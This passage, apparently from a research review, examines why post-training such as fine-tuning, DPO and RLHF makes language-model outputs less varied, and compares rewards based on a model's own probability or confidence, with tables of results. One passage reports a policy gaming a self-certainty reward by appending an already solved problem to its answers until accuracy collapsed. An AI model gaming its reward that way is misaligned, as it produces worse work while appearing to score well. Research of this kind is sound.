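A fourth explanation is that RLHF scores each response on its own. In 2023, Sophie Jentzsch and Kristian Kersting asked ChatGPT for jokes 1,008 times, and over 90% of the results were the same 25 jokes. Each of these may be a good answer, and a rater who sees it once has no reason to mark it down for repetition. The reward model also doesn't take into account what ChatGPT told other users. If one joke scores even slightly higher than the rest, the reward favours telling it every time.

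*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* addresses this by dividing a response's reward by the policy's own probability of giving it, so a joke gets a lower reward the more often the model tells it. The KL penalty is then needed only to keep the policy close to the reference model, not to prevent collapse.

These causes can also combine. A typicality bias may give the more typical of two equally good answers only a slightly higher reward, but the optimisation then exaggerates the difference.

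### At which stage do models lose variety?

In 2024, Robert Kirk and colleagues found direct evidence that RLHF makes summaries less varied, both among summaries of one text and across texts, but it made no meaningful difference to variety in instruction following, as Skobelev, Fithian and Han note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). Other researchers have attributed the loss of variety to supervised fine-tuning in reasoning tasks and to DPO in stories.

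In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through every stage of training, using 13 checkpoints that its developers released. For each prompt in 15 tasks, they drew 16 responses at a temperature of 0.6 and used numerical representations of sentences to measure how much the responses differed in meaning.

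The models were trained from the same base model in three ways. "Think" was first trained on 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models. "Instruct" started from Think's supervised model and was trained on another 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. "RL-Zero" went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

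| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning reduced variety the most on both of the first two routes. DPO removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, probably because Think had little left. The Instruct figure for supervised fine-tuning is a net loss, since the second round of examples restored a median of 40% across tasks of the variety that the first had removed. More supervised training can therefore increase variety if the new examples come from more sources.

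The results differ between tasks, which the averages don't show. This table gives the effective number of distinct responses among the 16, which would be 1 if all the responses meant the same thing and 16 if they had nothing in common.

| Task | Base | Instruct after supervised fine-tuning | Instruct after DPO | Instruct, final | Think, final | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR summaries | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 3.6–3.9 |
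| Short news summaries (XSum) | 5.2 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 4.5–4.9 |
| Stories | 6.9 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 6.7–7.0 |
| Contested questions (PRISM) | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4.2–4.6 |

On the Instruct route, supervised fine-tuning accounts for 1.2 of the 1.7 distinct TL;DR summaries lost and 3.7 of the 4.3 distinct stories lost. On short news summaries, DPO removed almost as much variety as supervised fine-tuning did. An explanation based only on preferences would not account for most of the loss on three of these four tasks.

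Even the loss of variety from DPO is not clear evidence of a human typicality bias. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the preference pairs came from models. Some pairs matched a stronger model's response with a weaker one's, and GPT models judged others. AI judges may favour probable text more than people do, so a typicality bias could still have contributed. The reinforcement learning stage used checkable rewards and no KL penalty, so it also differs from classic RLHF.

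Reinforcement learning seems not to have reduced variety in the RL-Zero models, but it also improved their summaries much less than full training improved the final Instruct model's. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the RL-Zero models' TL;DR summaries beat the reference summaries 33% to 44% of the time, compared with 26% for the base model and 78% for the Instruct model. A reward that changed the summaries more might also have made them more alike.

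### How much of the lost variety was worth having?

Some of the base model's variety consists of mistakes. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct responses only. The share of the drop in variety that remained was 83% on a test of following instructions, 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of programming problems and under 10% for another. Typicality bias, defined strictly as a preference among equally good answers, could explain only this remaining part. We don't know how large that part is for summaries, which have no single correct answer.

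The responses became less varied mostly in meaning. For stories, the Think model's average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, but its score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. If a preference for familiar phrases were the main cause, we would expect the phrasing to become less varied too. The higher score is only weak evidence against that explanation, because base models often repeat themselves at low temperatures, which would lower their scores. A bias towards typical plots or opinions would also fit the results.

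### Why can fine-tuning push variety either way?

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how supervised fine-tuning affects variety. Springer, Advani and colleagues found in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* that training on more examples made stories less varied. Skobelev and colleagues found that more examples brought variety closer to the human level, usually by increasing it.

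Skobelev and colleagues measure variety by how often two independent answers to the same prompt match. Two rolls of a fair die match one time in six, or 16.7% of the time. If a model outputs 6 with a probability of 73% and the other five numbers with equal probability, its answers match about 55% of the time. That is 3.3 times the rate for the die, and a ratio of 1 would mean that the model was as varied as the die.

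They applied this measure to three large opinion surveys. Four small instruction-tuned models from Google and Alibaba received a description of a demographic group and chose an answer to each question for that group. Before further training, three of the four had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers were much more uniform than those of real respondents. After training on about 3,000 or more examples of real answers, all four were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. The fourth model had started closest to the human level but got worse at first, and its ratio reached 2.2 on one survey before it recovered.

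The results were similar for Python programs, where the researchers compared the structure of solutions instead of counting exact matches. Two models started with more variety than human programmers and two with less, and fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four towards the human level. So instruction-tuned models are not always less varied than people.

The paper also proves that the model's matching rate differs from the human one by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. If that divergence is 0.01, the rates differ by at most 0.1. A model that imitates a varied population closely enough must therefore be about as varied as that population.

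When training uses few examples, random errors tend to reduce variety. Suppose the correct distribution is a fair coin, and training produces a 60–40 coin half the time and a 40–60 coin the other half. The trained coins are fair on average, but two flips of the same coin match 52% of the time instead of 50%. Random errors in a reward model could likewise favour one of two equally good answers, even if the raters had no bias. Systematic errors can either increase or reduce variety.

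The examples used by Springer and colleagues had a different effect because they were less varied than the text the base model had learned from. The better a model fitted these examples, the more its stories resembled one another in features such as setting, genre and the main character's name. Springer and colleagues also compared released base models with their instruction-tuned versions, at sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models generally wrote less varied ones. The developers of the instruction-tuned models also used preference training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning, but the experiments on the number of examples do.

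Their remedy separates choosing the content from writing it. During pretraining, the model learns to write a short description of a document's topic and other features before the document itself. Supervised fine-tuning then trains only the response, so the way the model chooses descriptions doesn't change. On stories, this closed about 85% of the gap in variety between the base model and an ordinary fine-tuned model of 2.5 billion parameters. So a large loss of variety can arise, and be mostly avoided, without any change to preference labels.

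The two studies suggest that supervised fine-tuning moves the variety of a model's outputs towards that of its training examples. The examples in Skobelev and colleagues' surveys came from thousands of people, while Think's came from only two models, which would explain its steep early loss of variety. Skobelev and colleagues started with instruction-tuned models and didn't test the earlier stages, so the studies don't show how those stages affected the models' variety.

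### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues, who measured the typicality bias on HelpSteer, also proposed a way around it that needs no training, called verbalized sampling. The user asks for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The researchers reported that this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one answer at a time.

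Their explanation is that different requests have different typical responses. The typical response to a request for a joke is one well-known joke, while for a set of jokes with probabilities it is a varied list. A model that favours typical responses would therefore give a varied list when asked for a set.

The improvement shows that the fine-tuned models can still produce varied answers. It doesn't show why they stopped doing so by default, because the other explanations also predict an improvement. If the supervised examples mostly contain single answers, fine-tuning may have narrowed single answers more than lists. If the cause is that RLHF scores each response alone, raters can still penalise repetition within a list, because the whole list is one response. And if the optimisation exaggerates small differences in reward, the model may produce the same joke or the same list most of the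 time, but that list would still contain five jokes.

Asking for several answers may also matter more than asking for their probabilities. Springer and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models to write several stories in one response and make them different, without asking for probabilities. This recovered some of the lost variety, although the stories remained less varied than the base models'. Variety still fell with size among the Qwen models but stayed roughly constant among the Llama models.

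Karouzos and colleagues tested a less successful change at inference time, making the Think models answer without first writing out their reasoning. They concluded that this restored no variety, but for TL;DR summaries, the effective number of distinct responses from the final model rose from 2.2 to 3.0. The share of summaries that beat the reference fell from 38% to 12.5%, so the extra variety may have consisted largely of worse summaries. This one intervention isn't enough to support the paper's broader conclusion that changes at inference time can't solve the problem.

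### The experiment that is missing

To find out how much typicality bias contributes, researchers would need to train models on preferences with and without it, keep everything else the same, and compare the variety of their outputs. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

The closest work changes the training method but keeps the preferences the same. For example, *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* measures how far a trained model's relative probabilities for two responses diverge from the preferences of its reward model. Changing the training penalty reduced this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT. The optimisation therefore contributes to the imbalance between responses, but these results don't show what it would do with unbiased preferences.

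A convincing version of the missing experiment could work as follows:

1. Start every run from the same supervised model, so that any variety lost during supervised fine-tuning is the same for all of them.
2. Simulate raters whose scores combine a measure of quality with α times the mean log-probability under the base model. Train some models with α = 0, some with the HelpSteer estimate of 0.57, and some with a higher value. The quality measure should come from checks of accuracy and coverage, because a reward model trained on human votes could already contain the bias.
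3. Repeat the comparison with real human preferences, using the original labels and a version corrected for typicality. Since any change to the labels could affect variety, add a control in which the same number of labels change at random.
4. Keep β, the scale of the rewards and the length of training fixed, and repeat each run with several random seeds. GX-Chen and colleagues' models often settled on a single number even when two numbers earned equal rewards, so one run per condition could be misleading.
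5. Sample many responses to each prompt, and compare variety among responses of similar quality. The prompts should include requests for names or mottos as well as summaries, since the predicted effect is much larger for very short texts.

Researchers usually measure variety by comparing words or sentence representations, but an experiment that used only those measures could miss part of the loss of variety. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examined the emotional arcs of stories and the ways they open. Both became less varied, even with training methods designed to preserve variety.

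The HelpSteer estimate suggests that typicality bias has a modest effect on summaries. The exponent of 1.14 calculated earlier for 40-token texts at β = 0.1 is loosely comparable to lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.88. Karouzos and colleagues sampled all their models at 0.6, which sharpens the distribution much more, and the base model still produced 4.2 distinct TL;DR summaries, compared with 2.5 for the final Instruct model. A bias of the estimated size therefore seems too weak to cause such a large loss of variety by itself, though it could matter a lot at β = 0.01.

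If the models trained with α = 0 kept most of the variety that the others lost, typicality bias would be the main cause of the loss during RLHF, and correcting the labels would be worthwhile. If both groups lost about the same amount, developers would do better to change the optimisation, or to ask raters to judge whole sets of answers, which would let them reward variety directly.

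## Can base-model probability serve as a reward, or be removed from one?

If people tend to choose text to which a language model assigns high probability, developers can use probability as a cheap substitute for raters' judgements, or treat it as a bias and remove it from the reward. Rewards based on a model's own probabilities have improved performance in mathematics, but most of them make the model worse if training continues. Researchers have done much less testing of removing probability from the reward, which risks removing quality along with the bias.

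### Scoring text by its probability

Researchers first used these probabilities to evaluate text, not to train on it. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, scored texts with BART, a model pretrained to restore damaged text. *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) writes the score of a text y, given another text z, as a mean log-probability:

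BARTScore(y | z) = (1/n) Σ log p(yₜ | z, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

If z is an article and y its summary, this is the same kind of quantity as in the HelpSteer regression. Another version makes z the summary and y a human-written reference. A bland summary then gains nothing from being probable itself, because the score depends on how well the summary helps the model predict the reference.

BARTScore beat the leading automatic measures in 16 of 22 tests on summaries, translations and descriptions of data. Yuan, Neubig and Liu also tried giving common words less weight, but no such scheme did better than weighting all words equally. Small details of the set-up can affect the results. In German–English translation, adding "such as" to the translation raised the correlation with human judgements by 3 points. GPTScore, from 2023, extended the idea to GPT-style models and put a description of the desired quality,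 such as fluency, into the prompt.

### A reward from next-token logits

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Generalist Reward Models* that every model trained to predict text already contains a reward model, which they derive from the logits.

1. Treat the logit Q(s, a) as the total reward to expect from writing token a after text s.
2. Define the value of a text so far as V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where the sum runs over the vocabulary and τ is a temperature.
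3. The reward for one token is its Q minus the value of the longer text s′ that results. This equals τ log p(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′).
4. Add up the rewards over a whole response y to a prompt x. The intermediate values cancel, which leaves r(x, y) = τ log p(y | x) + V(x).

V(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so this reward ranks responses by their total log-probability. The derivation assumes that the people who wrote the training text produced each text with a probability that rises exponentially with its reward, which implies that more common text is better. But web pages contain plenty of common text that nobody would want from an assistant.

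Li and colleagues tested the reward on RM-Bench, a set of response pairs for evaluating reward models. It scored the better response higher 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the best trained reward model they listed. But they computed the reward with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model trained further after pretraining, so the result is weak evidence about base models. Accuracy also fell from 86.9% on easy pairs to 49.4% on hard ones, where the worse response has the more elaborate style.

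The ranking also depends heavily on the prompt, so whoever writes the prompt partly determines which text counts as probable. The score agreed with preferences from an academic setting 77% of the time when the system prompt was about academic work, but only 30% of the time when it was about entertainment.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematical problems with this reward, using the untrained model as the scorer. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. In the example they show, the untrained model drifted into nonsense and Python code, while the trained one gave a short solution, so some of the gain may come from less rambling. They didn't compare the result with training on correct answers.

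Using this reward in RLHF is like having raters who care only about typicality. With τ = 1 and their KL weight of 0.01, the exponent on the original model's probabilities would be 1 + 1/0.01 = 101, before any rescaling of the rewards. The optimal model would almost always give the original model's most probable answer.

### Training on a model's own confidence

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewarded confidence instead. Their method, Intuitor, uses a quantity called self-certainty:

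self-certainty(y | x) = (1/n) Σ KL(U ‖ p(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, so the score measures how far the model's prediction is from a uniform guess. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a score of 0.43, while 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. The score at each step doesn't depend on which token the model then generates, so it differs from the log-probability of the text, although the two are often correlated.

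The model wrote seven solutions to each of 7,500 mathematical problems, and training raised the probability of solutions with above-average self-certainty. These are the accuracies in percent for Qwen2.5-3B, a base model:

| Reward | GSM8K (mathematics) | MATH500 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (writing code) | CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
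| Correct answer | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

On mathematics, rewarding self-certainty worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers, and it worked better on code, which wasn't in the training data. But much of what the model learns may just be how to give a coherent answer. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered chat prompts with repetitive nonsense and scored 0.2% on GSM8K. After training, it scored 71.1%.

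In these runs, the policy scored its own answers, so the scorer changed during training. Zhao and colleagues also tried keeping the original base model as a fixed scorer, which is closer to rewarding base-model probability. After about 100 updates, the policy had learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answers. This easy text raised the average certainty, and accuracy collapsed. A reward based on total log-probability would have discouraged this, because every extra token lowers the total.

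They concluded that updating the scorer prevents such exploitation, but *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that it doesn't always. As Qwen3-1.7B trained with Intuitor, its self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 between steps 30 and 80, while its accuracy on math problems fell from 73.4% to zero. A Llama model's accuracy also fell to zero.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) compared five rewards that don't require correct answers, again with a small Qwen3 model and mathematical problems. All five use the current policy's own outputs or probabilities.

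| Reward for a response | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Probability of the whole response | Answers became too short |
| Mean log-probability per token | Answers became repetitive |
| Low average entropy of the next-token predictions | Answers became repetitive |
| Self-certainty | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Agreement with the most common answer | Accuracy declined slowly |

The first two failures occur because extra text lowers total log-probability but can raise the mean. He et al. varied four training settings, including the KL penalty, but nearly all configurations eventually got worse. Even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

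They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, with mean log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial answer, whether right or wrong. But after training on six problems for which the highest-scoring sample was usually wrong, the model could still solve two new problems it hadn't solved before. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) names two conditions for success with entropy-based rewards: the base model must already give good solutions a reasonable probability, and its confidence must track correctness.

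Writing is closer to summarisation than mathematics is. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on good writing, then rewarded it for text with a high mean log-probability under the fine-tuned model. (This is a different group from the one that studied perplexity and length.) AI judges' scores rose on eight of nine measures, for example from 83.1 to 84.5 on a test of long texts, but the outputs became more formulaic.

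The reward did not help find the best sentences. A panel of AI judges marked the exceptional sentences in 10,000 texts, and these had a mean log-probability of −1.11, compared with −1.08 for the others.

### Why is weak agreement not enough?

A score that picks the preferred text 55% of the time seems like a weak but usable reward. Whether it is depends on what its highest-scoring texts look like, and an agreement rate barely measures that. Suppose a model's responses to a prompt are of three kinds:

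| Kind of response | Share | Mean log-probability | Raters' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled | 6% | Lowest | Bad |
| Ordinary | 93% | In between | Good, and unrelated to probability |
| Repetitive | 1% | Highest | Bad |

Raters prefer any ordinary response to a garbled one. In a random pair, the preferred response is then the more probable one about 55% of the time. Nearly all of the advantage over chance comes from pairs that include a garbled response.

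Suppose the model writes several responses and we keep the most probable. With no selection, 7% of responses are bad. With the best of two, about 2% are bad, because a garbled response is kept only if both are garbled. The share rises to 15% with the best of 16 and 63% with the best of 100, because a single repetitive response among the 100 will be chosen. Reinforcement learning can select much more strongly than that. Quality in this example rises and then falls, as He and colleagues found, although the raters and the score never change.

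Rewarding a model's certainty can fail even if certainty almost always agrees with correctness at the start of training. Lu and colleagues construct a simple model with three kinds of answer. At first, 80% of its answers are wrong with low certainty, 19% are correct with medium certainty, and 1% are wrong with high certainty. A correct answer therefore has higher certainty than a wrong one 99% of the time. Training on certainty raises the share of correct answers to 51.5%, then reduces it to zero as the high-certainty wrong answers replace them. Their proof leaves out the KL penalty, which would limit how far the policy moves but not change which answers earn the most reward.

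Probability also has to agree with people's preferences on the texts that training produces, and for OpenAI's log-probabilities this agreement had disappeared on samples from the RLHF model. A developer who wants to use probability as a reward should therefore have people rate the highest-scoring texts, and repeat this during training. Using probability only to discard very improbable texts is safer, because the agreement holds in that part of the range.

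### SimPO rewards a different probability

SimPO, the DPO variant without a reference model, also uses mean log-probability, which makes it easy to confuse with these methods. Its implicit reward for a response of n tokens is

r(x, y) = (β/n) log π(y | x)

where π is the model in training. For each preference pair, training minimises

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − γ)

where γ is a margin by which the chosen response should win. Here β only sets the scale of the reward, since there is no KL penalty.

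This is the same quantity, up to scale, as the mean log-probability reward that led to repetition in He and colleagues' experiments. But in SimPO, raters decide which of two responses should have the higher value, and training changes the model's probabilities to fit their choices. A reward based on base-model probability needs no raters, and its ranking of two texts never changes.

For example, suppose that at the start of training the model's mean log-probability is −3 for the response raters chose and −2 for the one they rejected. A base-model reward would favour the rejected response throughout training. SimPO raises the chosen response's mean log-probability relative to the rejected one's until the chosen response scores higher.

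SimPO also gives more weight at first to pairs like this one, where the raters' choice goes against the model's probabilities. Each update is scaled by one minus the σ term in the formula. With β = 2 and γ = 1, that factor is 0.95 for this pair, but only 0.27 for a pair in which raters chose the response at −2 over the one at −3. In DPO, both would start at 0.5, because its reward measures the change from the reference model, which is zero at first. SimPO still learns from the raters' choices, so it doesn't remove any typicality bias in them, and dividing by n doesn't remove a preference for length from the labels.

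### Subtracting probability from the reward

The second response to a correlation is to remove it. If the reward were exactly the sum that Zhang and colleagues propose, we could estimate α and subtract the typicality term:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − α × (mean log-probability of y under the base model)

With the HelpSteer estimate, a response with a mean log-probability of −2 would gain 1.14 and one at −3 would gain 1.71. This assumes that the effect is linear, that α measures only bias, and that the reward model learned the same weight the raters had.

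The second assumption is the most doubtful. If 0.30 of the 0.57 is there because more probable text is clearer, and only 0.27 reflects a preference for familiar wording, then subtracting the whole term also removes the reward for clarity. If the third assumption fails and the reward model has learned a weight of only 0.30, subtracting 0.57 leaves −0.27, and training favours improbable wording.

Nobody appears to have published a test of this correction on human preferences. The nearest experiment is the second half of the work on writing by Wang, Hou and colleagues. To counter the formulaic output, they changed the reward for each token to

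log π_s + k(1 − π_s)^λ log(π_s/π_b)

where π_s and π_b are the token's probabilities after and before fine-tuning on good writing, and k and λ are positive constants. The second term subtracts the original model's log-probability, so it favours wording that fine-tuning has made more likely. The factor (1 − π_s)^λ weakens this correction for tokens that the fine-tuned model is almost certain about.

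The corrected reward beat plain log-probability on all nine measures, raising the score on literature and the arts from 64.6 to 67.8. But when the researchers dropped the log-probability term and kept only the correction, the model did worse on all nine than it had before reinforcement learning. Its score on the test of long texts fell from 83.1 to 76.2. Log-probability had been maintaining the quality of the text as well as making it formulaic. These scores come from AI judges, and the original model was a chat model rather than a base model, so the size of the effect may differ with human raters or a base model.

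Post-hoc reward calibration replaces the straight line with a curve. It estimates the average reward at each level of some unwanted feature, then subtracts that average from each response's reward. Researchers developed it for length, but it could also work for log-probability. The method assumes that responses at every level are equally good on average. If garbled responses have very low probabilities and an average reward of −2, calibration adds 2 to each, and a typical garbled response then scores as well as a typical good one. Estimating the curve only from responses that independent checkers found equally accurate and clear would reduce this problem.

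### Changing the pairs or the instructions

Developers can also correct the data before training the reward model. If raters chose the more probable response in 57% of pairs, giving the other 43% a weight of 1.33 makes the two groups count equally. Favouring probable text would then do little to help a reward model fit the weighted pairs. But this assumes that unbiased raters would have chosen the more probable response half the time, which is wrong if good answers tend to be more probable. Balancing can also make reward models less accurate, as Singhal and colleagues found when they balanced for length. Balancing only pairs whose two responses are equally accurate and clear is safer but leaves fewer pairs to learn from.

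Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added new training pairs. They made these with rewrites like those in their tests and labelled the version with the exaggerated feature as worse. After fine-tuning on these pairs, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. The gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and performance on a general test of reward models held steady.

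They didn't try this with log-probability. A version for typicality could pair a summary in common words with one that states the same facts in rarer words. Labelling the rarer wording as the winner would train the reward model to give obscure text higher scores, so labelling such pairs as ties would be better. This still assumes that the common words don't make the summary more useful.

The simplest change is to give raters new instructions. A developer could ask them to ignore how familiar the wording sounds, or to score accuracy, coverage and clarity separately and then use a formula to compute the overall score. This assumes that raters notice the bias and can suppress it. OpenAI told its raters to value conciseness, but they still chose the longer summary more than half the time. No published test seems to have measured whether instructions change the typicality weight. A developer could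 easily test this by randomly splitting raters into two groups, giving each group different instructions for the same pairs, and running the regression on each group's choices.

### Rewarding answers that are rare and good

Some methods leave the raters' preferences unchanged and add diversity as a second aim. Diverse Preference Optimization, or DivPO, samples many responses to each prompt and scores their quality. It then pairs a rare, high-quality response with a common, low-quality one and trains the model to prefer the first, as DPO does. The model's own probability for each response is one measure of rarity. The method doesn't need an estimate of α, but it needs a reliable measure of quality. If that measure comes from a reward model with a typicality bias, many of the rare answers that the method is meant to find may score too low to be chosen.

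*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses a similar quality threshold in reinforcement learning. Its method, MoDA, has one model answer the same prompt in each of six numbered roles. An answer earns a bonus for differing in meaning from the most similar of the other five, but only if a reward model scores it above a threshold. The threshold depends on how well the original model does on that prompt. Without the threshold, the model could earn the bonus with irrelevant or malformed answers.

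With Qwen3-8B as the starting model, MoDA scored 0.482 for diversity, compared with 0.274 for DivPO, and its average accuracy on general tests was 7 points higher. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the model trained with MoDA gave 40 different answers, while the original model gave 18. The comparison with DivPO somewhat favours MoDA, because the diversity score resembles the measure MoDA was trained to increase. The 40 shades also depend on giving the model different role numbers. Without them, the model is meant to answer in its usual way, so a user who asks for a single answer may see little change.
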